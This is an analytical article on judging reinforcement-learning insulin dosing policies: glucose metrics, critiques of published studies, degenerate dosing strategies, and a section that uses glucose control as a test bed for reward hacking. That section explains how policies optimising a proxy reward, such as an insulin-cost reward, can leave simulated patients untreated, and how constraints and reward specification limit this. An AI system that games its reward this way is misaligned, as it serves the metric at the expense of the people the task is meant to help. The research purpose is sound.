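The function f(b) is zero at about 112 mg/dL, negative below that and positive above it. Each reading has a risk of 10 × f(b)². The LBGI is the sum of the risks of readings below 112, divided by the number of all readings, and the HBGI is the same for readings above 112. Readings of 70 and 180 each have a risk of about 8, while a reading of 54 has a risk of 18 and a reading of 40 has a risk of 36. The LBGI therefore gives a reading of 41 mg/dL more weight than one of 69, whereas time below range counts them equally.

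Averaging risk over a day can hide a brief, severe low, which is also a problem with rewards. A patient who spent an hour at 40 mg/dL and the rest of the day at 120 would have an LBGI of 1.5, slightly better than the 1.7 of a patient who stayed at a healthy 90 all day.

A 2017 consensus list of 14 standard metrics included both indices. The 2019 panel cut the list to ten for everyday clinical use, dropping the indices, counts of low and high episodes, and the division of results into day and night. Researchers still compute the indices, and *From data to insights*, which describes a software tool for glucose data, includes them.

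### The case for judging by glucose

If a policy keeps both high and low glucose rare, the timing of its doses arguably matters little. The evidence linking time in range to real harm is also reasonably good. Battelino and colleagues cite an analysis of the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large trial in type 1 diabetes. For each ten-percentage-point fall in time in range, the hazard of worsening retinopathy (eye disease) rose by 64 percent, and that of microalbuminuria (protein in the urine that signals early kidney damage) rose by 40 percent. A separate analysis of the same trial linked readings below 70 and below 54 mg/dL to severe hypoglycaemia.

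Time in range correlates with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. HbA1c is the only measure that researchers have tested prospectively as a predictor of complications. In data from 545 adults with type 1 diabetes, 70 percent time in range corresponded to an HbA1c of about 7 percent, and 50 percent time in range to about 8 percent. For type 2 diabetes, *Increased Derived Time in Range Is Associated with Reduced Risk* (Bergenstal, Hachmann-Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) links higher time in range to fewer major cardiovascular events, fewer episodes of severe hypoglycaemia and fewer microvascular events (damage to small blood vessels).

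These are associations, and Battelino and colleagues concede that nobody had run long-term trials to test whether sensor metrics predict outcomes. The trial behind the 64 percent figure predates modern sensors, so the analysis estimated time in range from seven fingerstick readings a day. *Complications of Diabetes and Metrics of Glycemic Management* found only one study, with 32 participants, that examined microvascular complications as a group. That study linked them to glucose variability.

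This evidence is also hard to carry over to learned policies, because the patients in these studies dosed insulin in ordinary ways, and in such patients time in range mostly measures high glucose. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, found that in 225 insulin-treated adults, time in range had a correlation of −0.91 with time above 250 mg/dL but 0.01 with time below 70 mg/dL. A clinician could therefore infer almost nothing about a patient's lows from their time in range. A policy that raised time in range by ten percentage points by dosing more aggressively might well reduce the risk to the eyes and kidneys, but the gain wouldn't show whether lows had become more common.

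### Expert ranking and the Glycemia Risk Index

Klonoff and colleagues wanted a single number that agreed with clinicians' judgement. They asked 330 clinicians with long experience of sensor data to rank two-week traces from those 225 adults, five at a time, from best to worst. Each trace received 22 rankings. They then fitted a formula to the average ranking, which Healio's *Glycemia risk index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control* (2022) gives in this form:

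GRI = 3 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

Each term in the glycaemic risk index is the percentage of time that glucose is under 54 mg/dL, 54 to 69, over 250, or 181 to 250. The best score is zero, and *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* reports a cap at 100. The formula's correlation with the clinicians' ranking was 0.95.

Three invented traces show where it parts from time in range.

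| Trace | % very low | % low | % in range | % high | % very high | GRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 75 | 20 | 4 | 24.8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 75 | 11 | 2 | 43.2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 88 | 4 | 0 | 24.8 |

A and B have the same time in range, but A meets every consensus target and spends about 14 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, while B spends nearly three hours there. The index separates them, with scores of 2.4 + 6.4 + 16 = 24.8 for A and 12 + 19.2 + 3.2 + 8.8 = 43.2 for B.

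C has the best time in range and the same GRI as A, but the patient spends almost an hour a day below 54 mg/dL, four times the limit. One percentage point of time in very low glucose adds as much to the GRI as 3.75 points in moderately high glucose, so a policy can offset severe lows by removing enough highs. Klonoff and colleagues recommend reporting the low and high components separately, which would reveal the difference between A and C. The low component, very low plus 0.8 × low, is 0.8 for A and 7.2 for C.

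In populations where low glucose is rare, the glycemia risk index (GRI) behaves much like time in range. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* found a correlation of −0.94 between the two in 147 children in Saudi Arabia. Children with a worse GRI tended to spend less time below range (r = −0.24), because high glucose accounted for most of their score. *Impact of glucose variability on the assessment of the glycemia risk index* found a similar correlation (−0.92) in another group of patients, but almost no relation between time in range and the index's low-glucose component.

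A strong overall correlation can therefore coexist with disagreement about lows. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) found this in *What do LLMs value?*, which tested five commercial large language models. They gave the models summary statistics for pairs of synthetic type 1 profiles, asked which showed better control, and built a ranking from the answers. They compared the ranking with time in range and with the GRI, which they treat as reflecting clinicians' preferences between glucose ranges. Newer models agreed with the GRI more closely than older ones. But when they varied the profiles, some models weighted mild lows and mild highs differently from the GRI. A study that reported only the correlation would have missed this difference, as would one that validates a policy's score by its average agreement with experts.

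The expert ranking has limits as a standard. Michael Kohn, one of the index's authors, told Healio that treating the clinicians' rankings as a measure of risk to patients takes "a leap of faith". The clinicians also ranked the glucose traces without seeing the insulin or meals behind them, so their agreement on trace A doesn't show whether they would have approved the doses that produced it.

### What the metrics discard

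Two weeks of glucose readings taken every five minutes come to 4,032 numbers. Shuffling them into random order would make the trace meaningless to a clinician but would not change any metric described so far, because each depends only on how often each glucose value occurs.

The order of readings matters particularly for lows. Suppose a patient has 60 readings of 60 mg/dL in a week, or five hours in total, which is 3 percent of the week and within the 4 percent limit. Those five hours could all fall in a single night, or they could be spread over 20 lows of 15 minutes each, about three a day. Time below range, the LBGI and the GRI would be the same in both cases if the other readings matched.

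The single five-hour low at night is more alarming than the 20 short lows. The patient may be asleep and unable to treat it, and a policy that leaves glucose at 60 for five hours has either kept giving insulin or given far too much beforehand. The short lows might call for a small change to meal doses. Counting episodes, a metric the 2019 panel dropped, would distinguish the two weeks but make the more alarming one look better, because it has only 1 episode. An evaluator would also need the length of the longest low and the time of day. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the GRI doesn't separate night-time risk from daytime risk.

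Five hours of low glucose in one night make up 1.5 percent of a two-week recording. Pooling patients hides that night further. If 29 other patients had no lows, the group average would be 0.05 percent and the median would be zero. This is why Fox and colleagues' separate count of catastrophic failures was useful.

A glucose trace also doesn't show what caused each rise or fall. The person in the worked bolus example, for whom 1 unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, might have a glucose of 130 mg/dL in mid-afternoon under either of two policies. Under the first, the earlier doses were right, and glucose stays at 130. The second gave 2 units too many, which would lower glucose to 50, but the person gets a sensor warning and eats 20 g of sugar. By the formula, the sugar offsets the extra insulin, and glucose again ends up near 130. Both afternoons count fully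 as time in range. If the second happened every day, the person would take 14 unnecessary units of insulin a week and eat 140 g of sugar to offset them.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that an algorithm that detects meals from glucose may mistake the rise after rescue sugar for a meal and give insulin for it. The person may then need more sugar, even though the glucose trace could remain acceptable throughout.

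High readings can also have different causes. Glucose might reach 220 mg/dL after lunch because the policy gave too little insulin, or because it gave the right amount and the pump's tubing was blocked. Both add equally to time above range. If the dose was too small, the policy should give more at lunch, but if the tubing was blocked, a larger lunch dose would cause a low once the patient had replaced it. Kohn describes the two GRI components as actionable because a clinician can use them to decide whether to reduce lows or highs. To decide which dose to change, the clinician still needs the record of insulin and food.

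### A reported mean of 80 mg/dL

A glucose summary can easily be mistaken for evidence about dosing. For example, in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a policy using eight weeks of records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. They trained it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available dose. The abstract reports a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL and 64.06 percent of time in the 70 to 180 mg/dL range, and presents both as signs of effective control.

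A mean of 80 is very low for someone taking insulin whose glucose is out of range a third of the time. If both figures came from the same readings, simple arithmetic would put a floor under the time spent low. Let p be the share of readings below 70 mg/dL. The share above 180 is then 0.3594 − p. To keep p as small as possible, set every low reading at 40 mg/dL, the point at which Taku and colleagues clip their sensor data, every in-range reading at 70, and every high reading at 180. No trace with these shares can have a lower mean, so:

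mean ≥ 40p + 70 × 0.6406 + 180 × (0.3594 − p) = 109.5 − 140p

For the mean to be 80.06, p must be at least 0.21, so the patients would spend at least 21 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL. That is about five hours a day and more than five times the consensus limit. Even if glucose could fall to zero, the share would be at least 16 percent.

The two figures probably don't describe the same readings, though. The article's body gives 80.06 mg/dL as the glucose level in one simulated state, at noon, an hour after a meal and a dose, while the 64.06 percent comes from the test data. The arithmetic also suggests a mismatch. If in-range readings averaged an ordinary 110 mg/dL, the overall mean would be about 85, above 80.06, even if every other reading were 40. So the 21 percent bound applies to the result as the abstract states it, but isn't evidence that the policy caused that much hypoglycaemia.

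The glucose value of 80.06 mg/dL earned the maximum reward of 10, and Taku and colleagues call it a healthy level. But an hour after a meal bolus, much of the insulin has yet to act, so whether 80 mg/dL is safe then depends on how much insulin and food remain to be absorbed. A clinician would want to know both before calling it good control, since the patient might be heading for a severe low.

The 64.06 percent is also hard to interpret as a result of dosing. Taku and colleagues compare the policy with a long short-term memory network, a neural network that here only forecasts glucose, and report a time in range of 62.10 percent for the network. A forecaster gives no insulin, so its time in range must be calculated from predicted or recorded glucose. The policy's figure appears in the same comparison, next to the policy's error in predicting glucose, so it may not reflect the effect of the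 recommended doses either. In any case, 64 percent is below the 70 percent target.

Taku and colleagues say that penalising lows more heavily reduced time below range, but the article's text doesn't say by how much. They offer an analysis of which inputs influenced the model as a way for clinicians to understand its decisions, but the plots explain predicted glucose, not the choice of dose. In their worked example, the bolus input raised the prediction by 2.9 mg/dL, which they attribute to a possible timing mismatch. The article doesn't summarise the doses the policy recommended, so readers can't check whether they were sensible.

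### What studies report

Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of systems without meal announcements. Of these, 44 evaluated glucose outcomes with insulin dosing included, and 14 of those used data from real patients. They mainly reported time in, below and above range.

Ibrahim and colleagues extracted the method, data source, cohort size, therapy type, meal-detection accuracy and these glucose outcomes from each study, but not the amount or timing of insulin. Individual studies may well have reported doses, but the review doesn't show how many did, and it compares systems only by glucose outcomes and detection accuracy. For example, a bolus calculator trained by deep reinforcement learning kept glucose in range 71.2 percent of the time and below range 0.9 percent, compared with 76.2 and 0.1 percent for a hybrid system. The bolus calculator did somewhat worse on both measures, but a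 reader can't tell whether its boluses were too late, too small or given for meals that never happened.

The three standard shares, time below, in and above range, should add up to about 100 percent, but some in the review's table don't. One system has 11 percent below range, 73 percent in range and 23 percent above, which adds up to 107 percent. The shares for one comparison treatment add up to only 67 percent. Medians needn't sum exactly, and some studies may have counted only part of the high range, but the table includes no explanation for gaps this large.

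Many of the human trials were also much shorter than the 14 days that the consensus panel recommends. One compared systems in nine people over the four hours after a meal, and another followed two people for 24 hours. In a one-day trial, the 4 percent limit on time with low glucose is 58 minutes, so one long low is enough to miss the target.

Ibrahim and colleagues recognise that good detection and glucose figures aren't enough, and warn that a system with excellent detection figures can still be unsafe if it doses aggressively. Under their proposed framework for interpreting studies, a study should describe the dosing logic, the limits on boluses and insulin on board, and how the system handles false detections. A study could describe all of these rules without reporting how much insulin the system actually gave.

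## Degenerate and clinically unreasonable dosing strategies

A degenerate strategy is a dosing pattern that scores well by exploiting the reward, the metric or the test setting instead of treating the patient well. Suppose a simulated patient eats an unannounced 20 g snack at four o'clock every day, and a policy learns to give 2 units of insulin just beforehand. For the person in the worked bolus example, this dose exactly covers the snack, and time in range is excellent. On the first day without a snack, the same dose lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL.

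Clinicians would also object to suboptimal policies and training failures, but both show up in the score. A suboptimal policy doses in a recognisable way but could do better. Fox and colleagues' PID controller, for example, delivers its meal insulin late, so glucose rises further than it needs to and the score suffers. In a training failure, the policy does badly even on its own reward. A degenerate strategy scores well, so an evaluator who reads only scores has no reason to look further.

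A policy that is right to depart from the standard formula is harder to recognise. The formula is a rule of thumb, and a program that has tried millions of doses may find something better. Changing the test conditions helps to show whether it has. If a good result disappears when meals move by an hour or the simulated insulin acts a little more slowly, it probably depended on the test setting.

### Where bad dosing comes from

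The reward may be wrong, in which case training the policy to optimize it more closely makes the dosing worse. Even if the reward is sound, the evaluation metric can fail to detect bad dosing. For example, time in range doesn't count the sugar taken to offset excess insulin, so a policy that gives too much insulin can still score well.

Patients in the simglucose simulator never change, so a policy can learn an exact dose that would be wrong for a real person on most mornings.

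A policy can dose strangely because its available doses are too coarse, even when everything else is in order. In the virtual nine-year-old from Fox and colleagues' study, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 103 mg/dL, so going from 170 to 120 mg/dL takes about half a unit. A policy that can give only whole units must either leave glucose at 170 or lower it to about 67. The policy might look neglectful or reckless to an observer, though it has no better option.

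The remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which cause is at work. In practice several often act together.

### Three policies trained on one reward

Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, trained three kinds of policy on the same reward and the same patient, and the three dosed quite differently. All three are versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of network Taku and colleagues trained. The patient was adult 9 in simglucose, one of the difficult patients in Fox and colleagues' study.

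The policies differ in what they know about earlier insulin. The plain DQN receives only the current glucose reading. A recurrent version, ADRQN, also receives the last 15 steps of its own dosing. The third, Effective-DQN, receives the current reading and a running total of past insulin:

Eₜ = 0.99 × Eₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁

Here a is the dose at each step, and E is a simple stand-in for insulin on board. If the policy gives no more insulin, E halves in about 69 steps.

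Basu and colleagues designed a reward to encourage time in a target zone and discourage large doses:

| Glucose, mg/dL | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| 100 to 150 | +10 |
| Below 100 and not clearly rising | −1 |
| Above 150 and rising | −1 |
| Below 70 or above 200 | −100, and the episode ends |

Each dose also incurs a penalty of 0.1 times its square. The task was simplified by lowering the upper glucose limit for ending an episode from 350 to 200 mg/dL, starting every episode between 150 and 195 mg/dL, removing sensor noise, and restricting doses to whole units from 0 to 5.

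They then ran one trained policy of each kind for ten test episodes from the same starting readings.

| Policy | Typical dosing | Episodes ending low | Episodes ending high |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 unit at every step | 10 | 0 |
| ADRQN | 0 to 5 units, often too much after meals | 4 | 6 |
| Effective-DQN | 0 or 1 unit | 0 | 10 |

Basu and colleagues describe the DQN's pattern as a constant low dose, but the total insulin given can't have been low, since every episode ended with glucose under 70. If a step lasts three minutes, as in some other work with this simulator, one unit per step comes to 20 units an hour, whereas Fox and colleagues' virtual adult needs about 50 units a day.

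This is a training failure more than a degenerate strategy, because the DQN's cumulative reward was barely better than that of a hand-written rule. The main cause is that the policy receives only the glucose reading and not the amount of insulin still active. A patient at 160 mg/dL may need insulin if none is active and no insulin if 5 units are still working, but the policy has to give the same dose in both cases. The hand-written rule also dosed from the reading alone. Its doses looked sensible, with 5 units at 190 to 200 mg/dL and less at lower readings, but every test episode still ended in hypoglycemia, as with the DQN.

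The other two policies are more instructive because they earned about the same cumulative reward, although one overdosed after meals and the other never gave more than one unit at a time. The reward didn't separate them, partly because an episode loses the same 100 points whether it ends at 69 mg/dL or at 201. These are very different events clinically. The consensus targets allow up to a quarter of the day above 180, and many people pass 200 after a meal. Effective-DQN's episodes ended at readings between 200 and 244, which would not have stopped the run under the original limit of 350.

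The narrow limits probably also encouraged ADRQN's overdosing, which Basu and colleagues attribute to an attempt to quickly bring down the spike after a meal. With 100 points at stake as soon as glucose passes 200, a large dose can look worthwhile even if it causes a low later.

The insulin penalty grows with the square of each dose, so it penalizes one large dose more than the same amount split into smaller ones. Giving 5 units at once loses 2.5 points, while giving 1 unit in each of five steps loses 0.5 in total. The DQN could therefore overdose the patient one unit at a time and lose only 0.1 points per step. These penalties are small next to the 10 points for a step in the target zone, so they alone are unlikely to explain why Effective-DQN gave only the smallest dose. Basu and colleagues suggest that 2 units, or more frequent single units, might have caused hypoglycemia, and that training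 with smaller doses would test this.

They regard Effective-DQN as conservative and count its avoidance of low glucose as an advantage, but they warn that they only observed this behaviour and did not guarantee it. The observation is also limited because each run stopped when glucose passed 200. The test therefore did not show whether the policy would have gone on adding single units until the insulin stacked.

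### A bolus rule that gives less insulin for dinner

A policy that looks wrong can also turn out to be justifiable. In *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning*, Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar (2020) studied dosing for people who inject insulin before meals instead of wearing a pump. They point out that nobody had shown the standard bolus formula to be optimal, and they tried to learn a better rule for three virtual adults in simglucose.

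Every simulated day had the same meals, with 50 g of carbohydrate at 6 am, 60 g at noon, 15 g at 3 pm and 80 g at 8 pm. They simulated 11,680 meals for each patient, or about eight years, with random doses in a plausible range. From these they estimated the long-run reward of every dose, given which meal was coming and the glucose reading before it. They then searched for the best settings of the standard formula, without its term for insulin on board, and compared it with the rule derived from their estimates.

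The learned rule tended to give more insulin at lunch than at dinner, even though dinner contained 20 g more carbohydrate. The table shows the percentage of time two of the patients spent in each glucose range over 45 test days. The third patient, adult 2, had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL throughout under both rules.

| Glucose, mg/dL | Adult 1, formula | Adult 1, learned | Adult 3, formula | Adult 3, learned |
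|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 70 to 180 | 74 | 84 | 53 | 55 |
| Above 180 | 19 | 16 | 39 | 45 |
| Of which 350 or more | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

There is a good argument that the learned rule is sound. Ten hours pass between dinner and breakfast, so any excess insulin from dinner acts while the patient is asleep and not eating, whereas lunch is followed by a snack three hours later. A clinician who saw lows every night might well reduce the dinner dose too, and many people already use a different carbohydrate ratio at each meal. Logé and colleagues acknowledge that the right settings vary over the day, yet the formula they tested used one set for all four meals. On this reading, the program learned an ordinary clinical adjustment, and the comparison was somewhat unfair to the formula.

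The counterargument is that the rule is fitted to the meal schedule rather than to the patient. The policy receives the name of the meal but not its carbohydrate content. Dinner was always 80 g, so the policy could not learn how much insulin a smaller or larger dinner needs, and the rule would give the same dose for 40 g or 120 g at the same glucose reading. The finding that insulin doesn't always rise with carbohydrate compares different meals at different hours, so it is not evidence that a person should take the same dose for a bigger dinner. Since simglucose patients respond to insulin identically all day, the smaller dinner dose can only reflect the spacing and size of the meals, and it could be wrong for anyone who has a late snack.

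The reward may have contributed. Logé and colleagues define it at each meal as a function of the glucose reading before that meal. If they computed it from that reading alone, a high peak after dinner would not lower the reward as long as glucose had come down by 6 am.

The favourable reading seems right for adult 1, because the lows disappeared and time above 180 mg/dL also fell. Adult 3's result is harder to defend. The lows disappeared and time in range rose by two points, but glucose ran higher around all three main meals. The patient spent 45 percent of the time above 180 mg/dL and 6 percent at 350 mg/dL or more, both outside the consensus targets. A clinician would probably check the basal rate before accepting this trade-off. The rule still doesn't seem degenerate, since it prevents real lows by a mechanism that would also work in a person, but it holds for only one timetable.

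At lunch, the learned rule for adults 1 and 2 lowers the recommended dose once glucose exceeds 300 mg/dL, which is plainly unreasonable. Logé and colleagues call this a numerical artefact and attribute it to a shortage of data at such high readings. Adult 2's glucose never exceeded 180 mg/dL in the test, so the fault could not affect any of that patient's results. It would matter only if something else went wrong, such as a missed injection.

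### Glucose control as a test bed for reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward, which the policy learns from, but lowers the true reward, which is taken to express what people really want. Simulated glucose control is convenient for studying this because the simulator can compute both rewards for the same run, no patient is at risk, and health and cost are two plausible goals that conflict.

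In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes on a proxy reward and scored them on the true one. They used four test environments: Fox and colleagues' glucose environment, traffic control, pandemic restrictions and an Atari game. The clearest example of the two rewards diverging comes from traffic control, where the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Larger networks stopped a car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. Average speed rose, but the people on the slip road waited indefinitely.

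Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards across the four environments. Five led to a lower true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. The exception was the glucose task, where they found no abrupt change. These failures occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most environments, so a good correlation before training is only weak evidence that optimising the proxy won't lower the true reward.

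In the glucose task, the proxy reward measured health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of insulin and emergency visits for hypoglycaemia. Pan and colleagues chose cost because some patients can't afford the lowest-risk treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin.

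The prices imply a break-even point:

1,350 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 4,200 units

A policy that gives extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 extra units, which is 84 days' supply for an adult on 50 units a day. If a larger network gave that adult 5 more units a day, it would have to prevent one visit every 2.3 years to cover the cost of the extra insulin.

Few clinicians would object to those 5 units if they made lows less likely. The result meets the formal description of reward hacking because the true reward fell as the proxy rose, but the policy did what a doctor would probably want. The result also doesn't show that the extra insulin followed a strange pattern. The break-even point depends on the price of insulin. At 3 cents a unit, it would be 45,000 units, and the same doses to the same patient might no longer count as reward hacking.

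### The same task with the roles reversed

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused the glucose task but swapped the two rewards. They trained policies on a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin and used health risk as the true reward.

They also proposed a stricter definition of reward hacking, built around a base policy, meaning one that already behaves acceptably. A score qualifies as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. This excludes scores that nobody would have chosen in good faith, such as the true reward with its sign changed. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

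J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here J is the expected cumulative reward, R is the true reward, π is the optimised policy and π_base is the base policy. For glucose, the base policy was a network trained to imitate a PID controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero mean lower health risk. The two middle rows show results for methods that keep the policy close to the base policy, each at its best setting.

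| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Cost proxy, kept close to the base policy's choice of dose | −73.4 |
| Cost proxy, kept close to the base policy's glucose levels and doses together | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health risk | −43.4 |

Training on cost alone made the total health risk more than eight times that of the base policy. If the total is a plain sum of Magni risk over 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days, the average risk per step is about 104, roughly that of a patient whose glucose stays near 600 mg/dL. A constant reading of about 35 would give the same average, but a policy that saves on insulin is far more likely to cause highs. Fox and colleagues' simulator allows readings up to 1,000, so a virtual patient can survive weeks at 600, which would put a real person in danger of ketoacidosis.

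The cost formula shows why withholding insulin pays. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, print both glucose rewards, which they credit to Pan and colleagues. The cost reward subtracts 0.32 for each unit of insulin. For each five-minute step below 70 mg/dL, it subtracts:

10 × 1,350 ÷ (12 × 24 × 365) ≈ 0.128

The divisor is the number of five-minute steps in a year, so a year of uninterrupted low glucose in effect costs as much as ten emergency visits. One unit of insulin therefore costs as much as about 2.5 steps (0.32 ÷ 0.128), or just over 12 minutes, of low glucose. Leaving out a 6-unit meal bolus saves as much as avoiding 75 minutes below 70 mg/dL, and the formula has no term for the high glucose that follows. A reading of 69 also costs the same as one of 40. The only other term is a very large penalty if the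 patient dies, so the cheapest treatment gives just enough insulin to prevent death.

This strategy is degenerate because the policy scores well on its training reward by leaving the patient untreated.

### What makes a reward "true"

In both experiments, a policy scored well on its training reward and badly on the other reward. Pan and colleagues count lower risk at higher cost as the failure, while Laidlaw and colleagues count lower cost at higher risk. A policy that reduces risk by giving more insulin, at higher cost, would therefore be hacking its reward in the first study and improving the true reward in the second. Simulation can't show which description is right, because the "true" reward is only the one the researchers chose as the standard for judging the other.

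Pan and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the objective of the glucose task. Their summary of the nine tasks gives it as minimising health risk, but in the text health risk is the proxy.

The terminology seems fair within the two studies. They were testing general claims about training, which required a fixed standard, but either assignment would do. The terminology becomes a problem when someone cites the glucose results as evidence about insulin dosing. Laidlaw and colleagues' version fits clinical judgement far better, since almost any doctor would reject a treatment that leaves glucose far outside the healthy range to save money. But cost matters too, and people do ration insulin because of its price.

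Neither reward includes everything a clinician would check. The cost formula ignores high glucose and its complications. The health formula printed by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adds an insulin penalty to the Magni risk, with one unit penalised as much as a single five-minute step at about 216 mg/dL. (The leading constant in their formula is 3.5506, where Fox and colleagues print 3.35506, and it gives the intended risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL.) The penalty for one unit is the same whether no earlier insulin is active or 6 units are, so the formula penalises stacking only through the glucose that results. A policy could do well on both "true" rewards and still dose in a way that a clinician would refuse to approve.

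### Staying close to an accepted policy

If nobody can write down the true reward, a cautious alternative is to train on the proxy but limit how far the policy may move from one that already works. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways of measuring that distance. The first is the difference between the doses the two policies would give in the same situation. The second is the difference between their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and gives a particular dose there.

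For glucose, the limit on doses alone gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand at its best setting, slightly worse than the base policy. The limit on situations and doses together reached −47.6 thousand, closing about 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and one trained directly on health risk. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which the new policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looks normal for the glucose reading that prompted it, but the shortfall accumulates until glucose is far outside the healthy range. A reviewer checking doses one at a time would probably approve most of them. Detectors like those Pan and colleagues propose, which compare a policy's actions with a trusted policy's, could have the same weakness.

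Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what such training can achieve. In words, with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the square root is 0.6, so the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true reward. A weaker correlation or a larger move away from the base policy raises that threshold.

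A developer needs to know r to use the bound, and measuring r requires the true reward, which nobody has. In the experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the limit and reported the one with the best true reward. A real developer couldn't choose the strength in the same way. The choice matters because, in the glucose task, only three of the seven strengths they tried for the χ² limit on situations and doses beat the base policy. The weakest limit gave a true reward of −164.0 thousand and the strongest gave −113.3 thousand, both worse than the base policy. A very tight limit should keep a policy close to where it started, so the poor result at the strongest setting may reflect unstable training, since results there varied widely between runs.

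Keeping a policy near accepted behaviour also leaves less room for strange dosing patterns, including patterns that no reward term covers. How much this protects against them depends on the base policy. If the base policy gives meal insulin late, as PID controllers do, the limit also makes it harder for the new policy to give it earlier.

### Specifying the reward in advance

Another response is to write a better reward. Researchers often do this by training a policy, looking at what it does, and adjusting the reward. This process is slow in simulation and dangerous with patients. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose EARS, a method that produces a reward without running any policy.

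EARS begins with a structured conversation between two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They turn a description of the task into a short list of measurable features, such as the amount of insulin given. The program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, and a person or a language model chooses the better outcome in each pair. The program uses these choices to calculate a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. Explicit comparisons therefore determine trade-offs such as the one between insulin and minutes of low glucose.

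Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on both glucose rewards, treating each in turn as the true reward to recover. They ranked 500 simulated treatment records by the recovered reward and by the original one, then measured the agreement between the rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The table compares EARS with asking a language model to write the reward directly. Both methods used Gemini 3 and started from a plain-language description of the goals.

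| Reward to recover | Model writes the reward directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Cost | 0.79 | 0.89 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.27 means the two rewards rank about 64 percent of pairs in the same order, and 0.85 means more than 92 percent. The averages come from only three repetitions, and the 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29, but the gap for health risk is still large. Giving the language model a much more exact description, written with access to the original formula, didn't help it write the health reward directly, which then scored 0.21.

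The test doesn't show whether training on the recovered rewards would produce degenerate dosing, which is the question that matters most here. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train policies on those rewards because training takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal policy in these environments is intractable. The 500 records came from policies at various stages of training on the original reward. A policy trained on the recovered reward could dose in ways those records don't include, and the agreement might not hold there. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the cost proxy correlated with health risk under the base policy, but that the correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy.

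The plain-language descriptions also show that a faithful copy of a reward can reproduce its flaws. A language model wrote them from summaries of the original formulas, to imitate what a careful person might write. The description of the cost reward includes the advice to "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive." EARS recovered that goal well, with a score of 0.89, but recovering it more closely is likely to make the resulting treatment worse.

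The description for the health reward includes an instruction to avoid insulin stacking, although the original formula has no term for it. The language model evidently added this ordinary clinical advice. If EARS had turned the advice into a penalty, the recovered reward would have been closer to what a clinician wants, but any resulting change in the ranking of the 500 records would have counted as an error.

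## Describing a policy's dosing: dose statistics, response curves and counterfactuals

An evaluator can describe how a policy doses before deciding whether the dosing is acceptable. The description starts from a log with one row per step, giving the time, the glucose reading, the insulin given and any carbohydrate eaten. A simulator produces a complete log, but a real person's log often lacks some of the meals and rescue sugar.

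### Statistics from the dose log

| Statistic | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Total daily dose per kilogram | Add up all the insulin, then divide by the number of days and by body weight |
| Basal share | Take the hourly insulin outside the four hours after each meal, multiply by 24 and divide by the total daily dose |
| Dose sizes | Sort the doses into size bands and give each band's share of the steps and of the insulin |
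| Zero and maximum doses | Count the steps with no insulin and the steps at the largest dose allowed, and divide each by the number of steps |
| Delay from meal to insulin | Add up the insulin in the two hours after a meal and find when the policy had given half of it |
| Insulin on board at each dose | Run a decay formula through the log and note its value just before each dose of 1 unit or more |
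| Insulin while glucose is low or falling | Add up the insulin given when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, or below 100 and lower than 15 minutes earlier |

The cut-offs here are choices, and an evaluator should fix them before looking at any results.

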